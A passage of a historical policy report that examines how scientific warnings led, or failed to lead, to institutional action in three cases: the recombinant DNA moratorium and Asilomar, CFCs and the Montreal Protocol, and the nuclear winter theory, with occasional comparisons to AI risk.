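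The outcome in Cambridge counts against the fear that ordinary citizens would ban what they did not understand. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the city's ordinance applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, whoever paid for the work. The historian Luis Campos returns to this episode in a recent essay for *Science*. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he remarks that people often weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies in familiar ways, even when the technologies differ.

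Congress enacted none of the federal proposals of the 1970s, but Johnson records that several states and localities adopted rules of their own. The National Library of Medicine states that none of the federal, state or local proposals became law, which is wrong about local government.

Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977. Members' proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. One Senate bill and one House bill got through full committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A bill introduced in 1980 would only have required people not covered by the NIH rules, including companies, to tell the government what they were doing. Congress took no action on it.

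The scientific case for legislation weakened while Congress was considering it. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. Having working guidelines also made a new law look less urgent. Together, these removed much of the pressure on legislators, though it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

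### Relaxing the rules

The NIH first loosened the guidelines substantially in December 1978. It also added a procedure for changing them, with public notice and open meetings, and appointed 14 new members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the required containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted most K-12 experiments from the guidelines.

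In the spring of 1981 Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning what remained of the NIH guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, so his change of mind shows how far expert opinion had moved. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review for certain experiments.

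In Britain, a government working party that included Brenner reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. In 1978 Britain used its workplace safety law to require every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work. This gave British regulators legal power over industry that the NIH lacked. The same scientific warning could evidently lead to binding rules where a suitable law already existed.

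### Why the biologists succeeded

In 1975, only a handful of laboratories in the world could do this research (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*), and their leaders knew each other. Most of the American laboratories depended on the NIH for funding. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) lists the field's small size and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter. She also includes the threat of lawsuits and future legislation, which made inaction look risky to the scientists themselves.

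The scientists who signed the letter were asking for restraint that they would have to exercise themselves, and nobody could dismiss them as outsiders who misunderstood the work. Cohen and Boyer, whose method had caused the alarm, both signed, agreeing to put off experiments that they were better placed than almost anyone to do.

But expertise had not been enough in an earlier episode in the same field. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard isolated a single gene for the first time, then called a press conference to say that the work was "far more frightening than hopeful". They worried about eugenics and other misuse by governments. According to Distillations, some scientists were hostile, some were amused, and research went on as before. Beckwith and Shapiro knew the science as well as anyone, but they warned about distant abuses of genetic engineering in general and did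 not name anything specific that other laboratories should stop doing.

Berg's group named two types of experiment, asked for a delay rather than a ban, and proposed a meeting at which the delay could end. This made the request easy to grant. Scientists could comply by doing other experiments for a few months, and the NIH director had only to appoint a committee.

A usable proposal was also already available in what Kingdon calls the policy stream. Singer notes that laboratories already used physical containment equipment for known germs. The National Cancer Institute had safety rules for tumour viruses, and some participants at Asilomar wanted simply to apply them.

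Institutions acted on recombinant DNA before any recombinant organism had hurt anyone, which shows that action doesn't always require a disaster. An earlier scare may have helped. Around 1960, researchers discovered that some batches of polio vaccine, grown in monkey kidney cells, contained the monkey virus SV40. Studies of several million recipients had found no change in cancer rates, but the contamination gave virologists a vivid example of how a laboratory virus could reach the public unnoticed.

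### What the meeting left out

The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they dealt with "the means, not the ends", as quoted by GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Social scientists and historians also criticised the biologists for deciding on the restrictions among themselves, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026).

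Some scientists made this complaint at the time. Science for the People, a group of politically radical researchers that included Beckwith, argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Participants received copies of the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it.

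The exclusion of weapons looks worse now than it did then. Governments had agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, so the organisers could reasonably think weapons were someone else's responsibility. But Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In June 1982 the NIH committee again declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the treaty already covered it.

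Even so, a prohibition in the NIH guidelines could not have stopped a Soviet military programme, and a conference that took on weapons and eugenics as well as safety might have agreed on nothing. Some evidence for the second point comes from the anniversary meeting that Campos and others held at Asilomar in February 2025. They invited a much broader group of about 300 people, including social scientists, activists and Indigenous representatives, to discuss five broad themes. The participants produced 27 public statements, each of which needed support from only a tenth of those present. Cobb, who attended, contrasts this with 1975, when the scientists had one limited aim that they could settle by a vote. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2025 organisers were not trying to write a single set of rules.

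The lack of public involvement is harder to defend. Residents of Cambridge later heard technical evidence and reached a workable decision, and the NIH eventually added more non-biologists to its committee. Neither step stopped the research. The organisers could probably have included a few such people in 1975 without losing their agreement, though the meeting moved so fast that even many of the scientists struggled to follow work outside their own specialities.

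### Self-interest and the threat of legislation

Critics also suspect that the scientists regulated themselves mainly to keep others from regulating them. Cobb writes that they accepted rules because they feared federal regulation would be harsher. The record of the meeting partly supports him. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who voted against the final statement, worried aloud about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation", and the lawyers' talk visibly affected the audience.

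There were also financial grounds for suspicion. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, with Cohen and Boyer as inventors. According to Cobb, Berg learned of the application only weeks before Asilomar and was horrified. Cobb thinks the whole exercise would have looked self-serving if the news had come out. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

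Stanford argued that a patent would help it keep the use of recombinant DNA safe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) finds little sign of this in the commercial races that followed. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules while competing to clone the insulin gene. Self-regulation had worked well when complying delayed rivals by only a few months, but it came under strain once being first could make a fortune.

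The rules were serious despite the mixed motives behind them. Berg had stopped his own experiment in 1971, before there was any prospect of legislation. The NIH made its guidelines stricter than the scientists had proposed, and they stayed largely intact for two and a half years. If fear of Congress helped produce them, the threat of a law achieved some of what a law would have. The clearest shortfall compared with a law was in the private sector, where compliance remained voluntary.

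Hurlbut (2025) objects in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation of this kind may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. The National Library of Medicine, by contrast, credits the scientists' efforts with calming public fears. Both could be right about different periods. In the short run, the warning itself did much to create the fear, and Fredrickson describes about five years of angry argument before relations recovered.

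### A hazard smaller than feared

Within a few years most biologists believed that they had overestimated the danger. According to Grace, this was partly because mutant organisms tend to be weak and DNA moves between species in nature more often than scientists knew in 1975. Watson came to regard the whole affair as a mistake, and Cohen and Boyer also criticised the process.

Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as NIH director and so has a stake in the verdict, argues that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned afterwards. This seems right, because in 1975 the researchers could not find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of the ones they feared, and a mistake might have been irreversible. Berg and colleagues wrote in their conference statement that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected. They designed the rules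 to be relaxed if that turned out to be true, and the rules were later relaxed.

The precautions delayed promising research and made laboratories pay for facilities that turned out to be unnecessary. They also had some benefits that did not depend on the original fear being justified. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better physical safety in laboratories among Asilomar's most important results.

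The moratorium and the guidelines succeeded as institutional action, but because the hazard was small, the case is not evidence that the rules would have contained a large one. A leak of a dangerous organism might have revealed weaknesses that nobody had reason to notice.

### Asilomar as a model

People have invoked the Asilomar conference for many later technologies, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to draw up the Asilomar AI Principles. Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that the conference had become a "mythical sort of event". At the anniversary meeting he described three competing accounts of it: that scientists governed themselves responsibly, that they disrupted good research for no reason, and that an elite protected itself from outside oversight. There is evidence for each, and they are more compatible than they sound, since the same people could have been sincerely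 worried, mistaken about the danger and keen to stay in charge.

Grace examined whether Asilomar offered any encouragement to people preparing for risks from AI, and she found similarities between the two cases. The biologists' predictions were speculative, drew on several disciplines and could not rest on past accidents. Most of their precautions would have been wasted if the danger was imaginary, and the same is true of much work on AI safety. But the risks were less novel than those from AI, and action had more support from the field's leading scientists than it did in AI in 2015, when she was writing.

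The timing also differed. Berg's group was trying to stop experiments that other laboratories had already planned, whereas Szilard in 1934 was worried about a reaction nobody had observed. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists and their funders will sometimes act on a theoretical danger, but much weaker evidence that they would do so if most of them expected the danger to be decades away.

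## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974–1987

When two chemists warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974, companies had already used the gases for decades to cool refrigerators, and later to pressurize spray cans, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. This report includes the case because the warning ended in a treaty even though it rested on models of the atmosphere, as the later warning about nuclear winter did.

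Just over thirteen years passed between the warning and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty signed in September 1987. By the time British scientists reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica in May 1985, the United States had banned most CFC sprays, and governments had agreed to work towards limits on the gases themselves. Many accounts still give the ozone hole most of the credit for the treaty.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

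In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the gas ever released was still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where it would eventually go. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs quickly. They barely react with other gases, and they dissolve so poorly in water that rain does not wash them out.
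2. Over many years they drift up into the stratosphere. At 20 to 40 kilometres, short-wave ultraviolet light, which cannot reach the ground, splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine is now free to attack more ozone.

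UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* explains that each CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the chlorine comes out of this cycle unchanged. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if production stopped growing, concentrations would climb to between 10 and 30 times their level at the time. The gases also take years to rise to the ozone layer, so any loss of ozone would probably worsen for some time after people noticed it. This was an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, since waiting for visible harm would mean accepting decades more of it.

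### The warning and the aerosol ban

The *Nature* paper called for better estimates but did not call for government action, and Rowland (1987) recalled that it passed "almost unnoticed". That September he and Molina held a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. They warned that losing 10 per cent of the ozone layer could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They also called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and household sprays. Within weeks, the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel. Molina later described going to policymakers and the press as "the only way to ensure that society would take some measures" (quoted in IISD, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone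 Layer*).

The request was well chosen because aerosol sprays accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps.

The CFC industry asked for time. DuPont, which owned more than half of US production capacity, told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for more research. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that the company also stressed the cost of acting too soon. A DuPont spokesman estimated that businesses tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans and added over $8 billion a year to the economy. Others attacked the scientists personally, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were KGB agents.

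Industry opposition began to weaken in June 1975, when the household products company SC Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays. Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month. In September 1976 the National Academy supported the chemists' hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out a month later anyway, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

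In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies banned CFC propellants except in essential products such as asthma inhalers. EPA (1993) estimated that the ban cut CFC use in American sprays by about 95 per cent, and total American consumption by nearly half. Shoppers and manufacturers had begun reducing CFC use in sprays before the ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) shows that CFC releases from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

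The ban was a binding rule, and the warning clearly helped cause it. The agencies relied on studies that the warning had prompted, and they restricted the products that Molina and Rowland had named. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, so observed damage could not explain the decision. Popular histories often get this episode wrong. *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* says the EPA banned all CFC production in 1978, but companies could still make CFCs for refrigerators, foam and solvents. The Option Space, an AI governance newsletter, makes the opposite mistake and credits industry with holding off regulation until 1985.

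### The stall and the Vienna Convention

Progress in the United States then stopped for several years. Congress had authorised the EPA in 1977 to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. But when the agency proposed in 1980 to extend controls to other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

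The scientific case also weakened. The National Academy had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The new Reagan administration was unsympathetic to further regulation. The early success in removing CFCs from sprays made further action harder, because the public then lost interest.

The critical case study *Du Pont* quotes DuPont's 1979 argument for waiting: "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". This was correct but a poor reason to wait, because Molina and Rowland had predicted a long delay between the release of CFCs and damage to the ozone layer.

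International work continued through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose governing council backed a programme on the ozone layer in 1975. A World Plan of Action for research followed, which UNEP dates to 1976 and IISD to 1977. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to share research and take "appropriate measures", but the convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect ozone. Although the convention was a treaty, it set no limits, so on its own it does not count as institutional action here.

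UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) records that the conference also adopted a resolution on a protocol for CFCs. This resolution did more than the convention because, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, it allowed UNEP to start negotiations on actual limits.

The British paper on the ozone hole appeared on 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna Convention was adopted. AI Impacts nevertheless lists the convention among the results of the discovery.

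### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. Japanese scientists had published low Antarctic readings the year before, but had not recognised their importance or brought them to policymakers. Farman organised news conferences and confidently blamed CFCs, though he could not yet prove it.

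Scientists had expected a slow, slight decline in ozone, and no model had predicted a sudden collapse over one continent. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that during the treaty talks most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly and thought it might have natural causes.

Formal talks opened in late 1986. The United States wanted strong controls, and the European Community led the opposition. Benedick's team found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Late in the talks, opponents inside the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The argument drew ridicule, and President Reagan personally confirmed that he wanted strong controls.

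On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve production and imports of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals, in 1992, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The protocol took effect in January 1989, so it reached the top of the outcome scale.

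Andersen and colleagues call these first controls "meagre", but the negotiators had designed the treaty to start modestly and become stricter. Panels of independent experts would periodically review the evidence, and governments could then tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Because scientists knew the danger mainly from models, it helped that countries could sign without first agreeing on how bad it was.

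The treaty's design proved useful almost immediately. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic hole. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the losses. Within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and later revisions expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. Andersen and colleagues expect ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of this century.

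The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to refuse imports of the controlled chemicals from any country that had not joined. Many factories that used CFCs in developing countries belonged to multinational companies based in member states, or exported to rich markets, so their owners had reason to comply wherever the factories were.

Poorer countries still had a grievance. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, but use was growing fast elsewhere and could have undone the treaty. Governments therefore created the Multilateral Fund at the 1990 London meeting to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. Some accounts wrongly treat the fund as part of the original bargain.

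### Why governments agreed in 1987

*Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* describes the protocol as a "direct response" to the British paper. Benedick sees it as preventive action, based on theory before anyone had shown a global loss of ozone. He has a stake in that version, since it makes the diplomats look far-sighted. Maxwell and Briscoe's middle position is more convincing. They argue that the hole prompted political action even though scientists could not yet explain it. The campaign had stalled before 1985. A year after the discovery, environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

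World CFC production had also started growing again and was back at its mid-1970s level. Models that differed on much else predicted serious ozone losses if rapid growth continued.

Fear of skin cancer gave people a personal reason to care about the ozone layer, and it probably helped a great deal with the aerosol ban. But people had the same reason to be afraid in the early 1980s, when nothing happened, so fear cannot explain the timing of the treaty. UNEP's groundwork alone cannot explain it either, because ten years of meetings had not produced a single limit on CFCs. The meetings did give diplomats a forum and permission to negotiate before the public became alarmed, which helps explain how they finished the treaty only 28 months after the British paper appeared.

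American leadership and DuPont's change of position are harder to separate. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy accepted international controls, and DuPont then stated its support for a limit on worldwide emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard, but it conceded that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth.

The Option Space attributes this reversal to the "profitable CFC alternatives" that DuPont had developed. According to DuPont's statement, however, the company had identified possible substitutes by 1980 but had no market for them, and it estimated that bringing them into large-scale use would take about five years with the right incentives. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The substitutes would cost customers five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The prospect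 of regulation therefore made the substitutes worth developing, which in turn made regulation easier to accept.

DuPont's managers maintained that they had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe make a good case that profit mattered more. CFCs had become a poor business with flat prices, while substitutes promised higher margins and fewer competitors. But in 1986, two DuPont specialists modelled the effects of growing production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. The company also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and it preferred a treaty that would bind its European rivals as well.

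The 1978 aerosol ban left American producers with too many factories, and they lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. Partly as a result, by 1986 American producers had less to lose from limits on CFCs and more to gain if the limits applied to everyone. Without the ozone hole, the talks authorised at Vienna would probably still have gone ahead, but they might well have ended later or with weaker limits.

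## Nuclear winter, 1982–2026

According to the theory of nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would cool the planet enough to ruin harvests even in countries that were not bombed. Five American scientists presented the theory to the public in October 1983. Carl Sagan, the best known of the five, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all but a small fraction of their nuclear weapons. The US government paid for years of research on the theory, but nobody has shown that either country changed its nuclear policy because of it.

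### How burning cities could cool the planet

Scientists had studied radioactive fallout for decades, and later the damage nuclear explosions would do to the ozone layer, but had largely overlooked smoke. In 1982, Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in West Germany, and John Birks of the University of Colorado pointed this out. They calculated how much smoke burning forests would put into the air after a nuclear war, but did not estimate how far temperatures would fall.

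Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, divide the process into steps:

1. Fire. The heat of the explosion ignites buildings and vegetation. Broken gas lines and burning fuel stores spread the flames, though rubble can smother them.
2. Smoke. The fires give off soot and other particles. Very intense fires make less smoke overall, but more of it is soot, which absorbs light well.
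3. Lofting. Hot air carries the smoke upwards. In a firestorm, winds rush in from all sides and feed one powerful column, which can push soot into the stratosphere. Sunlight then warms the soot, and it rises further.
4. Spread. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. It hardly ever reaches smoke in the stratosphere, so soot there can last for years while winds carry it around the globe.
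5. Cooling. The soot absorbs sunlight high above the ground. The upper air warms, while the surface becomes darker, colder and drier.

Researchers can observe parts of this sequence in wildfires and volcanic eruptions, but they cannot safely test all of it. An error at one step affects every later step.

### The 1983 study

Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, came to the subject by studying Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the spacecraft's instruments showed that the dust was warming the air and cooling the ground. Sagan and two NASA scientists, James Pollack and Brian Toon, used the same physics to calculate how much volcanic eruptions cool the Earth, and their results agreed well with measurements. They then joined Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman to study nuclear war.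 The group is known by the initials of its members' surnames, TTAPS.

Its one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could calculate how smoke and temperature changed with height but not how they varied from place to place. For example, it could not show winds bringing mild ocean air over a frozen continent.

The group ran several dozen war scenarios. In the baseline case, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons (equivalent to 5 billion tons of TNT), a fifth of it on urban or industrial targets. *Nuclear winter*, which TTAPS published in *Science* on 23 December 1983, reported that wars of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and bring land temperatures to between −15 °C and −25 °C. The oceans would cool much less. According to Scouras and colleagues, the baseline temperature reached about −20 °C a month after the war and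 stayed below normal for some 300 days. Popular accounts sometimes misreport the land temperatures. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, for example, gives them as a fall of 15 to 25 degrees in the average global temperature.

Another TTAPS scenario, which mattered more politically, was a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, in which small warheads exploded in the air over cities. The cold and darkness were almost as severe as in the baseline case, because the smoke depended more on how much of the cities burned than on total explosive power. This implied that a country could ruin its own harvests by attacking, even if its enemy never fired back.

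Other scientists criticised the model for having only one dimension, treating rain crudely, and neglecting feedbacks, such as snow reflecting sunlight and cooling the ground further. TTAPS acknowledged large uncertainties. Sagan argued that the uncertainty was not reassuring, since researchers had underestimated the effects of nuclear weapons before.

### Sagan's campaign

Almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Sagan publicized them before *Science* had printed the paper. His article appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. A two-day conference, "The World after Nuclear War", opened in Washington the next day, and journalists and officials from more than 20 countries attended.

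*Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the group wanted the credibility of peer review but also wanted publicity while the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The group was also somewhat lucky in its timing, because the US had just invaded Grenada and restricted reporting from the island. One of the campaign's promoters said in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) that returning reporters "had to come back and write about something else".

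Sagan did most of the publicity for the nuclear winter theory, though he had contributed less to the science than his colleagues. Three of them worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Sagan talked him out of his objections, according to Smithsonian magazine. The public came to associate the theory with Sagan alone, so people who disliked him or his politics had a reason to dismiss it.

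*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), published in *Parade*, described frozen crops and mass starvation. It told readers that they could still save civilisation "if we so choose", but did not name any measure for them to support. That winter, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) appeared in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, which had a much smaller audience. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which it put at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads worldwide. The two countries had close to 50,000 between them.

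Sagan's request was precise and addressed to specific governments, so vagueness cannot explain why it failed. But he was asking two rivals to give up most of the weapons on which they based their security, because of a calculation less than a year old. Bohr had asked Roosevelt and Churchill for much less in 1944, and they had turned him down.

### Congress and the Pentagon

Congress held hearings in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks. Sagan and other scientists, including opponents of the theory, testified several times in 1984 and 1985. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded research. Congress also required the administration to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies. This response counts as "funded study" on the outcome scale.

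Congress ordered the Department of Defense to review the science and its policy implications. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger delivered the first report in March 1985. He accepted that nuclear war might affect the climate, but argued that this would only strengthen the case for preventing war through the existing policy of deterrence. He also defended the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against missiles. He rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter alone would deter Soviet leaders and allow the United States to relax.

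George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, called the report "mostly mush". Some members of Congress complained that it avoided discussing military operations and biological effects, and Congress asked for a fuller version. The department's second report, in March 1986, again stressed the uncertainties and recommended no change in policy. It drew on the work of Edward Teller, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and strongly supported SDI. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that scientists knew too little to say how much.

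The second report also presented SDI as an answer to nuclear winter, since a shield would destroy missiles before they could set cities on fire. This argument was weak if TTAPS was right that 100 megatons over cities was enough to cause a nuclear winter, because a shield facing an attack of several thousand megatons would have to stop nearly every warhead.

### What defence analysts said in private

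Malhotra and Jaworek reviewed declassified documents and concluded that some Pentagon and NATO officials took nuclear winter more seriously than they admitted, and played it down because they saw that it could undermine nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that a country might use its weapons, which is harder to believe if using them would starve the country that fired them.

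J. J. Gertler, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US military, wrote in January 1985 that European allies might doubt the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them if the smoke would also harm Americans. The Soviet Union, which had larger conventional forces, might gamble on American hesitation. Small "battlefield" weapons would no longer be a separate category, because any of them could help to start a nuclear winter. Gertler recommended avoiding cities and forests, using smaller and more accurate weapons, and ensuring that commanders knew the likely effect of each strike on the United States before ordering it.

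In 1984 Livermore researchers reported that they "qualitatively confirmed the conclusions" of TTAPS, and they wanted the remaining uncertainties studied. The Pentagon instead cited those uncertainties as a reason not to change policy. It briefed NATO on its position in March 1985. Malhotra and Jaworek report that NATO then promoted research that made the effects look smaller and began refusing to fund work on the effects of nuclear war.

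These documents are good evidence that defence analysts understood what the theory meant for deterrence, but weaker evidence that officials privately believed it. Gertler did not work for the Pentagon, and the paper shows what officials could have read rather than what they thought. Officials could also have had honest doubts about a one-dimensional model, since later models often predicted milder effects. Some probably did have such doubts and also found them convenient.

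### Nuclear autumn and Kuwait's oil fires

In the summer of 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic outcomes, such as human extinction, were now very unlikely. They had used a three-dimensional model, in which the oceans kept the land warmer and rain washed out some of the smoke. Their result became known as "nuclear autumn".

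The name "nuclear autumn" made the predicted cooling sound milder than it was. A drop of several degrees in the growing season can ruin a harvest, and Thompson and Schneider still thought the consequences could be serious. But their finding weakened Sagan's case for cutting arsenals below a threshold. If cooling increased gradually with the amount of smoke, there was no obvious number of warheads below which the world would be safe.

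The dispute also left the science unsettled. In the early 1990s, researchers improved their models by linking the atmosphere to the oceans and running longer simulations. Scouras and colleagues report that these models still predicted that average land temperature would fall by 10 to 20 °C.

In January 1991, around the start of the Gulf War, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the Persian Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt farming in South Asia. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

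The failed prediction was a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. Separate wells burning across a desert do not form the single intense column of a firestorm. Smoke from large forest fires has risen much higher, and observations suggest that sunlight can lift it further. Still, Sagan had made the prediction in public, and its failure gave his critics an easy example.

### Did the theory help to end the arms race?

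Some of the best evidence that nuclear winter influenced events comes from Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 1985, Reagan told the *New York Times* that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner, and mentioned nuclear winter by name. Smithsonian magazine reports that Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act.

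Malhotra and Jaworek, drawing on the historian Paul Rubinson, write that Sagan's fame helped spread the idea of nuclear winter among Americans and energised the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Rubinson argues that the theory influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons, even though scientists and politicians kept fighting about it, and also resonated in the Soviet Union.

There is a reasonable case that the theory of nuclear winter influenced public debate, but its influence on policy is harder to show. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and they consider it "particularly speculative" to claim that it helped to end the Cold War. In 1984 the political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress that there was no public sign of any effect on Soviet strategy or civil defence. Soviet sources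 drew only one policy lesson from the theory, that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. But Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985, so Gouré's testimony does not rule out an effect on him.

The timing of Reagan's statements also counts against a large effect on him. He said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before Sagan's *Parade* article. Malhotra and Jaworek describe his 1985 joint declaration with Gorbachev as a change of direction, but it repeated those same words.

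The treaties do not closely resemble what Sagan requested. In 1987 the two countries agreed to abolish their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, whatever their targets. The START treaty of 1991 still allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, several times the upper end of Sagan's threshold for the whole world. Nuclear winter may have strengthened a desire for arms control that both leaders already had. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to cut military spending and diplomatic reasons to praise an American scientist to an American president.

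### Why interest faded

Scouras and colleagues suggest that the US government lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because of disagreement about what to do, persistent scientific uncertainty, and the mixing of science with politics. However, the decline seems to have started earlier. By their count, the number of papers peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell. The end of the Cold War also cannot explain why officials rejected policy changes in 1985 and 1986, when interest was still high.

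Disagreement about what to do seems more important. People who accepted the theory could use it to argue for deep cuts in arsenals, smaller warheads, targeting away from cities or a missile shield. Some argued that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened deterrence and was therefore a reason to change nothing. Congress could agree that the danger deserved study without agreeing on any of these policies.

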